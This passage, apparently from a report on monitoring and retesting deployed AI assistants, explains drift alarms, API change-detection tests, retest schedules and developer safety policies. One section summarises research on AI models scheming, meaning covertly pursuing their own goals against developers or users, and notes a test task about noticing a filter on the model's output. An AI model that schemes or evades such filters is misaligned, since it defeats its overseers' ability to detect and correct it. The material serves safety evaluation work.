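Any delay in labelling responses delays the alarm by the same amount. If reviewers take two weeks to label each response, the alarm at height 5 comes about 3.1 weeks after the rate of harmful responses rises. An assistant that receives two million requests of this kind a year would give nearly 1,000 more harmful responses in that time than at the old rate.

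The chart depends heavily on the assumed starting rate. An assistant that passed with 4 harmful responses in 1,000 may well have a true rate of 0.4%. At that rate, the alarm at height 5 would sound after about 4,400 responses on average, or every nine weeks, even though nothing had changed. Evaluators who set the starting rate too low would soon learn to ignore the alarm. They can use a cautious estimate from the evaluation, or tune the chart on the first months of monitoring, provided the plan specifies how they will do it and how users will be protected until then.

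The chart can also raise an alarm while the assistant is still acceptable. If the rate rises from 0.2% to 0.5%, which is half the 1% boundary, a chart with height 5 raises an alarm after about 2,350 responses, or 4.7 weeks. The company may want that alarm, because something has evidently changed, but the alarm alone doesn't show that the rate has reached 1%.

### Fifty-two false alarms a year

The number of false alarms grows with the number of things the company monitors. Suppose it tracks 20 endpoints, such as 20 kinds of harm, and tests each one weekly at the 5% level. If nothing is wrong, it should expect 20 × 52 × 0.05 = 52 false alarms a year, with at least one in 64% of weeks. Staff who investigate false alarms most weeks are likely to stop investigating carefully.

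Replacing the weekly tests with 20 cumulative sums at height 5, each fed by 500 responses a week, would cut false alarms to about ten a year. Cutting them to one a year would require an average run length of 20 years, or 520,000 responses, on each chart. A height a little above 7 is enough, because each extra unit of height multiplies the time between false alarms by roughly 2.7. Each unit adds only about 120 responses to the detection delay, so a rise to 1% would still set off the alarm in about 1.7 weeks.

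Labelling is the expensive part, because 500 responses a week from each of 20 endpoints require 10,000 labels. If the company instead spread 500 labels a week over all 20 endpoints, each would get 25, and an alarm that needs 568 responses would take about five months.

### Alarms only for harmful changes

Control charts need a known starting rate, and the evaluation only estimated it. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed an alarm that allows for this uncertainty and ignores changes too small to matter. The user chooses a tolerance, such as a 5-point drop in accuracy. The method then works in three steps:

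1. From a labelled sample taken before deployment, calculate an upper confidence limit on the original error rate.
2. After deployment, keep updating a lower confidence limit on the new error rate, using a confidence sequence so that constant checking doesn't inflate the error.
3. Sound the alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

If the new rate stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen level, which is split between the two limits. The labels can arrive late or in batches. The inputs can also keep changing, and the method then tracks the average error rate since deployment.

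In a simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas recalculated an ordinary limit with a 10% error rate as data came in. The limit was soon wrong at some point in more than 10% of runs, while the confidence sequence was wrong in fewer than 10%. Correcting the ordinary limit for every recalculation made the alarm slower.

They also tested the method on images. They gave a network trained on clean handwritten digits batches of 50 blurred, shifted or scribbled-on digits, and set the alarm for a 10-point rise in the error rate. Only shifting the digits in a random direction was consistently harmful, although to a person it is arguably the mildest of the changes. In a second experiment, with photographs and a tolerance of 5 points, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently set off the alarm. An alarm that monitored the inputs instead of the errors could have gone off for all of these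 changes.

When harm is rare, uncertainty in the original rate can make the alarm miss a large increase. With 4 harmful responses in 1,000 and half of the 5% error allocated to the first step, the upper limit on the original rate is about 1.02%. With a tolerance of 0.3 percentage points, the alarm goes off only if the lower limit on the new rate exceeds 1.32%. An assistant whose rate had tripled from 0.4% to 1.2% would probably never trigger it.

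The method also works with a fixed threshold, so the company could instead sound the alarm when the lower limit exceeds 1%. If the rate jumped to 2%, the alarm would sound after roughly 800 responses. If it rose to 1.2%, even a bettor who knew the new rate would need about 16,000 responses, or more than seven months of audits.

These delays are long because this kind of alarm, unlike the evaluation, treats the assistant as safe until the data show otherwise, so a small audit makes the alarm slower to sound. With only 25 labels a week, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the pass still holds. The plan should report the average delay in detecting the rise that matters, alongside the false-alarm rate.

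### Guarantees on the run length

Limiting the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm is a strict requirement for a product that may run for years. Many companies would accept occasional false alarms if the average time between them was long enough. An e-detector gives that weaker guarantee. Zhou and colleagues mention e-detectors as the counterpart of e-processes for finding when a change happens. The idea can again be explained as a bet.

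A new bettor with $1 starts at every response and bets that the harm rate has risen. With the two rates from the cumulative sum, each harmful response multiplies a bettor's money by five and each clean one multiplies it by 0.992. The alarm sounds when the bettors' combined money reaches a fixed threshold, say $26,000. If the rate is still 0.2%, every bet is fair, so after n responses the bettors together hold $n on average. The average run length in responses is therefore at least the threshold in dollars, which here means 26,000 responses, or a year of audits.

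The cumulative sum is the logarithm of the richest bettor's money, so the same kind of argument guarantees that its average run length at height 5 is at least e⁵, or 148 responses. The exact calculation gave 51,400. Because general guarantees can be so far below the actual run length, it is worth calculating the run length directly if the plan can justify a model as simple as one harm rate.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a similar conversion for their own test, in which a new copy starts at every observation and the first to reject raises the alarm. If each copy has a false-alarm probability of 5%, the guaranteed average run length is only 1/0.05, or 20 observations. Reusing the evaluation's 5% in such an alarm would therefore guarantee almost no protection against false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another method to the same problem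 and finds that the expected delay is shorter for larger rises in the error rate.

### Conformal martingales and WATCH

Another family of methods needs no assumed harm rate. A conformal test martingale scores how unusual each new case is, for example by how far a model's prediction was from the truth, and ranks that score among the scores of earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The martingale tracks the winnings of a hypothetical bettor who wagers that the ranks are not equally likely, and the alarm sounds when those winnings reach a threshold.

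The weakness of this approach is that any change in the data can trigger the alarm, even a harmless one. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the martingales behaved much the same during a slow harmless drift as during a slow harmful one. They also failed to detect a problem when the data had been bad from the first observation, because the bad cases looked normal beside one another.

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to prevent the needless alarms by comparing new inputs with old ones and giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new. If young patients become more common, for instance, the method compares the next patient mostly with earlier young patients. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. If the main alarm sounds and the second martingale has also detected a change, the likely cause is a shift in the inputs too large for the weights to correct. If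 only the main alarm sounds, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

On data about medical spending, where a harmless shift began after 500 cases, an ordinary martingale raised needless alarms and WATCH did not. With photographs, WATCH ignored slight changes in brightness and sounded when they were severe, though the averages come from only five runs. Prinster and colleagues also measured how many cases each method needed to detect a harmful change, over 200 runs:

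| Data | WATCH, at most a 1% chance of any false alarm | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same limit | WATCH, average run length of 20,000 | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The paper's headline claim, that WATCH is more than three times as fast, holds under the strict limit. Under the run-length guarantee, which most monitoring would use, WATCH is modestly faster on two datasets and no faster on the third. The method by Podkopaev and Ramdas tests whether the error rate has risen, while WATCH can raise an alarm over any pattern in the ranks, including one caused by an improvement.

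A theorem in early versions of the paper was wrong because it omitted an assumption about how new cases may depend on the order of earlier ones. Prinster and colleagues corrected it in the fifth version, which includes a three-observation counterexample, and say that the experiments are unaffected. None of the experiments involved a language model. To use WATCH on the chat assistant, the evaluators would need a strangeness score for conversations and a reliable way to weight them, and they would still have to wait for labels.

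### When doctors act on the alert

Prinster and colleagues explain their method with a hypothetical hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A shift towards younger patients would be harmless because their risk is low and easy to predict. A shift towards much older patients, or a new microbe that is especially severe in children, would be harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas give a related example from diagnosis, where a flu season changes how common a disease is, while a mutation or a partly effective vaccine can change its symptoms. Both changes can happen together.

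In hospitals, the labels also depend on what doctors do after an alert. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Before doctors act on the alerts, 60% turn out to be correct. Once doctors treat flagged patients early and prevent half of the cases, only 30 develop sepsis, and the share of correct alerts appears to fall to 30%. The model is as accurate as before and is now helping patients, but a chart that tracks false alerts would signal that it had failed.

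The distortion can also make the model look better than it is. Suppose the model flags 60 patients with sepsis and misses another 20. Its sensitivity is 60 out of 80, or 75%. If doctors order extra blood tests only for flagged patients, they may overlook 10 of the 20 cases the model missed. Sensitivity calculated from the records would then be 60 out of 70, or 86%.

A hospital can reduce the problem by running the model silently for a few months before anyone sees its alerts, which gives a starting rate that the alerts haven't affected. Once staff can see the alerts, it can record when treatment began and test a random sample of unflagged patients as thoroughly as flagged ones. Withholding alerts at random would give the best estimate, but is hard to defend once doctors believe the alerts save lives.

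When a filter blocks one of the chat assistant's responses, the text still exists, so reviewers can score what the model wrote as well as what the user saw. But the company's actions can still change the measured harm rate when the model stays the same. If the company suspends users who keep asking for dangerous instructions, the rate falls because those requests disappear, and if it later suspends fewer people, the rate rises again. The monitoring record should therefore include changes to suspension rules and filters, with their dates.

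### Checking whether it is still the same model

A company that builds its assistant on another firm's model can't control what that firm runs behind its API (the interface through which programs send requests). The company can test for a change directly, without any harm labels, by sending the same prompts again and comparing the answers. But answers to the same prompt vary from one request to the next even if the model stays the same.

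Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two samples of text, one from the interface and one from a trusted copy of the model or an earlier date. Their measure of similarity counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The distance between the samples is

average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

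If both samples come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. The test rejects that hypothesis when the distance is too large to be chance. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. Its power was much lower against the mildest form of compression.

Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and some were further from the original than a completely different model would have been.

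*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer access to well-known models. At one of three providers, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave different answers from the official models on both mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a provider as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

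Hourly checks need a cheaper test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one that sends the letter "x" and asks for one token of output and the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages. On small, deliberate changes to five open models, it had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues, and hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146. It could detect a single step of additional training. However, only 23% of the interfaces that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, return the probabilities.

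Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 interfaces for more than four months, for a total of about 43 years of hourly checks. At the 5% level, that many checks would have given nearly 19,000 false alarms. They instead raised an alarm only when the difference between two neighbouring 24-check windows was above a fixed minimum and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule flagged 37 changes on 29 interfaces, or 0.86 per interface per year, and 34 of the 37 affected models with openly published weights. None of the providers they asked confirmed a change, so nobody can calculate how many alarms were false or how many changes the rule missed. They suggest that a cumulative sum might work better but did not try one.

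*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that doesn't need the probabilities. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output, so that the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other at temperature 0. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and one of the answers disappears. On a benchmark of small changes, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year, while the test by Gao and colleagues reached 0.88 for $67.

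If each check uses only three answers to one such prompt, an unchanged model gives the same token all three times in a quarter of checks. Chauvin and colleagues therefore averaged over up to five prompts and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They found eight changes in 23 days of daily checks on 53 interfaces. A public change log confirmed that in one case the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

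These tests are so sensitive that most of their alarms may have nothing to do with safety, since new hardware can also change the output. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) comes closer to the question in the plan. It tests whether the distribution of a behaviour score, such as harmfulness, has shifted by more than a tolerance the user sets, and its limit on false alarms holds however often the user checks. A sensible arrangement is to run a small identity test every hour and follow any alarm with a test of behaviour.

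Faults that affect only some requests are harder to catch. Chauvin and colleagues report that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a fault affects 16% of requests at random, three test requests will all miss it 59% of the time. A rule that counts only changes lasting at least four days could also miss a fault that comes and goes.

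A harm-rate alarm would also have difficulty detecting the fault. If the fault raised the harm rate from 0.2% to 1% on the affected requests, the overall rate would rise only to about 0.33%, far below the rise that the cumulative sum was designed to detect. Evaluators have a better chance if they record the server and software version that produced each audited response, and keep a separate chart for each. Every extra chart adds false alarms, so the plan has to set the alarm heights for all the charts together.

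## From alarm or update to retest

When a drift alarm sounds, the company has to decide whether people can keep using the assistant while someone finds out what happened. It should settle this in the plan, before it is under pressure. The plan also has to cover other events, because a pass applies to one version of the system, one kind of use and the attacks people knew about at the time. For the running example, the company might agree on these rules:

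| What ends the pass | Who hears first | Service meanwhile | What the evaluators rerun | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drift alarm | Head of safety and evaluators, within a day | Restricted | The check on the judge, then the full test | 14 days |
| A change to the system | Evaluators, before the release | Old version stays in use | The full test, or a shorter one that the plan allows | Before the release |
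| A change of use, such as opening the assistant to schools | Evaluators, before the company signs a contract | Closed to the new users | The full test, with prompts from the new use | Before the new users get access |
| A new way of eliciting harm | Head of safety, within hours | Affected topics restricted | The new attack, then the full test and the over-refusal test | 3 days for the attack, 14 for the rest |
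| Six months since the last full test | Evaluators, two months ahead | Normal until the expiry date | The full test | Before the expiry date |

Business customers should hear about a suspension on the same day, since they may have relied on the pass. Developers that have signed the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) also have deadlines for telling the authorities about serious incidents. They have two days if their model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. Each period starts when they learn that their model was involved, or was reasonably likely to have been. The first report doesn't have to include the root cause, so a developer can send it before finishing a retest.

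Restricting the service matters because a retest takes time. At two million requests a year, the assistant answers about 77,000 in 14 days. At the overall harm rate of 1.15% from the earlier role-play example, about 880 of those answers would be harmful. Switching off role-play would cut that to about 115, if users didn't reword their requests.

New attacks need a faster response than a full test allows. In October 2024, Anthropic said it planned to start patching new jailbreaks at once and, where it couldn't patch immediately, to adjust the model's prompting to reinforce the safety rules. It would then retrain its classifiers and test them against the new attack. Such a stopgap changes the system, and it might make the assistant refuse a nurse's question about a safe dose. But holding it back until the full test was finished would leave users with a version the company knew to be unsafe.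 The analysis plan can let emergency repairs go live at once and keep the affected topics restricted until the assistant passes the full test.

### Warning, suspension and retest

The drift alarm's cumulative sum rises with each harmful response in the weekly audit and falls slightly with each clean one. Higher sums can trigger stronger action.

| Level | When it applies | What the company does |
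|---|---|---|
| Warning | The sum reaches 3 | Labels 2,000 responses a week instead of 500 until the sum returns to zero; service continues as normal |
| Action | The sum reaches 5 | Suspends the pass, restricts the service and looks for the cause |
| Retest | The company has repaired the cause, or found nothing to repair | Runs the full test on fresh prompts against the original 1% boundary |

If the harm rate has risen to 1%, the sum needs about 250 more responses on average to rise from the warning level to the action level. Labelling them takes half a week at the normal rate and less than a day at the higher one. If the harm rate is still 0.2%, a warning comes about every 12 weeks, and roughly seven in eight warnings end with the sum back at zero. Each false warning requires fewer than 800 labels. The company would suspend the pass needlessly about once in two years.

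The retest may have to be larger than the original test. An assistant that has drifted to 0.5% is still acceptable, but the retest would need about 1,900 prompts, rather than 1,000, to give it an 80% chance of passing. A team that can label 2,000 responses a week would need one week to label them, so a 14-day deadline leaves a week to find and fix the cause of the drift.

The boundary should stay at 1%. A company with a suspended product has an obvious reason to decide that 1.5% is acceptable after all.

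### Why a retest needs new data

The responses that set off the alarm are a biased sample. If the alarm sounds on the fourth harmful response since the sum was last at zero, the observed rate over that stretch is always at least 2.2%, because more clean responses in between would have kept the sum below 5. This holds even if the true rate is still 0.2% and the alarm is false.

Suppose the evaluators add 182 such responses, four of them harmful, to 1,000 new ones. The exact limit for 1,182 responses is six harmful ones, so only two of the new responses can be harmful. An assistant with a true harmful-response rate of 0.2% would pass 68% of the time, compared with 95% if the evaluators counted only the new responses.

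Pooling can also hide a problem. Suppose the company combines 13,000 responses from before the change, 26 of them harmful, with 500 from after it, 10 of them harmful. The overall upper limit is about 0.35%, so the assistant would appear to pass comfortably even though its recent rate was 2%. The retest should therefore use only responses from the repaired version. The alarm data can still help the company find the cause.

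The old test prompts may also have lost their value, either because the developer fixed the exact failures they revealed or because the prompts entered the training data. Under the *Code of Practice*, signatories agree not to train their models on outside evaluators' test prompts or the responses to them without permission. A company that sends its prompts to another firm's model should check that its contract includes a similar promise. The evaluators can also run the old set alongside the new one. If the assistant gives 2 harmful responses to 1,000 old prompts and 12 to 1,000 new ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the old set is probably no longer a fair test.

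Repeated retests give an unsafe assistant more chances to pass. Without the halving rule for repeated attempts, an assistant at the boundary would have about a 30% chance of passing within a year if the company retested it every month until it passed.

Scheduled retests cause the opposite problem for a good assistant, which can fail one by chance. If its true rate of harmful responses is 0.3%, it would pass all four quarterly tests of 1,000 prompts each less than half the time. If each test used 1,568 prompts and allowed up to nine harmful responses, it would pass all four about 91% of the time.

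### Agreeing on changes in advance

A company can avoid some full retests by describing future changes, and the tests they must pass, in the original plan. US medical device makers can do this with a predetermined change control plan. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the device application. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one, but other modifications can still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

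Suppose the maker of IDx-DR, the eye-screening software, wanted to add a second camera model. Its change control plan could call for a new sample of patients photographed with that camera. The lower confidence limits would have to be above 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity, as in the original trial. If the software met both criteria, the maker could add the camera. Otherwise, it would keep the old version.

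The chat assistant's plan could cover monthly retraining of the filter in the same way. The company would release a retrained filter only if the assistant gave at most 4 harmful responses to 1,000 fresh prompts and refused at most 38 of 1,000 legitimate ones. A new underlying model would fall outside the plan and need a full evaluation.

A medical device regulator approves the criteria before anyone has seen how the modified product performs. An AI company that writes its own change plan has no such check unless an outside body reviews the plan. The method also depends on foresight. Developers can easily foresee adding a second camera, but they often don't know what a new language model will be able to do until they test it.

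The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction for high-risk systems, which need a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment don't count. The same retraining could therefore be routine for one provider and a substantial modification for another that had not planned it.

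The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written post-market monitoring plan, collecting and analysing data on each system's performance throughout its life. It does not set a harm rate at which the provider must retest.

### Compute, months and new capabilities

The EU's *Code of Practice* applies to the most capable general-purpose models and combines triggers with a schedule. Signatories choose trigger points in advance, such as an amount of training compute or a date, at which they run "lighter-touch" evaluations. They must also list in each model's report the foreseeable conditions under which their case for the model's safety would no longer hold. A company could include the action level of its drift alarm in that list, though the Code doesn't require a number.

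If one of those conditions occurs and seriously undermines the safety case, the developer must carry out a new risk assessment and update the report. It must do the same after a material change in the model's capabilities or use, or after a serious incident or near miss. When the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish this work before releasing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" rather than a fixed deadline. If the risk is no longer acceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

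Signatories also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. An unchanged model can still need a new assessment if its use changes.

Developers' own frameworks differ more. The nonprofit METR (2025), in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, collected the rules in force in December 2025:

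| Developer | What triggered a new evaluation or assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements |
| Naver | Three months, or sooner if performance grew sixfold |
| Microsoft | At least every six months |
| Google DeepMind | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |
| OpenAI | A significant change in how people could use the model, or an unexpectedly large gain in capability |
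| Amazon | A major update that could meaningfully enhance capabilities |

Effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, gives a definite trigger for retesting, but the trigger protects users only if a model that passes will stay safe until the next test. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer against sixfold growth in effective compute. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and that it could not predict one with confidence using its techniques.

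Anthropic has also had trouble with fixed intervals. Its first policy required evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. It said the extra days had improved the evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Rushing is a risk, since some of the company's evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as asking it to reason step by step. But doubling the interval is a large correction for a three-day delay. A plan could instead allow a two-week grace period, during which the company may not release anything new.

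The February 2026 rewrite dropped the compute trigger, as thezvi points out. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it releases a model. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy gives no numerical threshold for "significantly".

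thezvi objects that three to six months is a long time when new models arrive every two months, and that the policy has no gate a model must pass before release. The separate analyses partly answer the complaint about timing, but an analysis is not a test that a model can fail. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Dropping that commitment probably matters more than dropping the compute trigger, because a retest protects nobody if the company can carry on after a fail.

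### When models change faster than tests

Developers can reasonably object that they update their models faster than anyone can run full evaluations. If the company updated the assistant every week and ran the 1,000-prompt test each time, it would need 52,000 labels a year, twice as many as the weekly audits need. An independent evaluation that takes 20 business days would still be running when the next three updates arrived.

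The company could screen each update with a short test of, say, 200 prompts and run the full test only if the screen produces at least one harmful response. An update with a harm rate of 0.2% would pass the screen 67% of the time, but one at the 1% boundary would pass 13% of the time. Reducing that 13% to 5% would take 299 prompts, which is already the size of the smallest possible full test. A screen that counts the same kind of harm can therefore save prompts only by missing more unsafe updates.

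A screen can be shorter if it measures something more common than the harm, but then the result has to predict the harm. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) checks such predictions. A model schemes when it covertly pursues its own goals against the wishes of its developers or users. In May 2024, Apollo built tests of reasoning about oneself and tracking what others know, two abilities that a scheming model would need. It later built tests of scheming itself and ran both sets on 22 models, 100 times per test.

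The early tests predicted the later results poorly. For many cut-offs, some models scored below the cut-off on the early tests but above it on the scheming tests. The easy versions were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were uninformative or misleading. Many hard tasks depended on one unusual insight, such as noticing that a filter was changing the model's own output, and even very capable models missed it. Apollo considers the early tests clearly too unreliable for high-stakes use and recommends measuring the dangerous ability directly where possible. It also warns that the study was small and informal, and that its scheming tests measured a mix of ability and inclination.

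A company also needs many unsafe versions to establish a screen's miss rate. Even if all 22 models had been unsafe and a screen had caught every one, the upper 95% limit on its miss rate would be about 13%. To show that the rate is below 5%, a company would need 59 independent unsafe versions, and the screen would have to catch them all. Few companies have that many, though they could train some as positive controls.

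Another proposal is to test each update for non-inferiority to the last fully tested version. This stops small declines from adding up across updates. But it may not be quicker than a full test, since the comparison in the earlier example took 4,000 prompts to rule out a rise of 0.3 percentage points.

Non-inferiority also doesn't guarantee that the update is below the boundary. An assistant that passed with 4 harmful responses in 1,000 has an upper limit of 0.91%, so an update that is worse by less than 0.3 points could have a rate of about 1.2%. The full test has to be strict enough that its upper limit plus the margin stays below 1%. If it allows only 2 harmful responses, the upper limit is about 0.63%, and adding 0.3 points gives about 0.93%. However, an assistant with a true rate of 0.3% would pass that stricter test only about 42% of the time. The chance of error in the two tests together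 can also reach 10%.

Because every shortcut misses some unsafe updates, the plan should limit how many updates can rely on one full test. Suppose 5% of updates push the assistant past the boundary, and the screen misses 10% of those. Each update has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe and entering service undetected. The chance that this happens at least once is 4.9% over 10 updates and 22% over 50. To stay under 5%, a company with weekly updates would need a full test every ten weeks, or about five a year instead of 52.

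Nobody knows these percentages in advance, so the company should start with a low limit and raise it only if the full tests keep confirming the screen's results. The weekly audits offer some protection between full tests, but by the time an alarm sounds, the company may have already replaced the version that caused it.

A company can also slow down. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen safety and security, although no incident had forced it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed requiring risk assessments before training or internal use and letting regulators block either. Six weeks would be long enough for an independent evaluation, though Anthropic did not delay the model to make time for a statistical test, and competitors may not follow.
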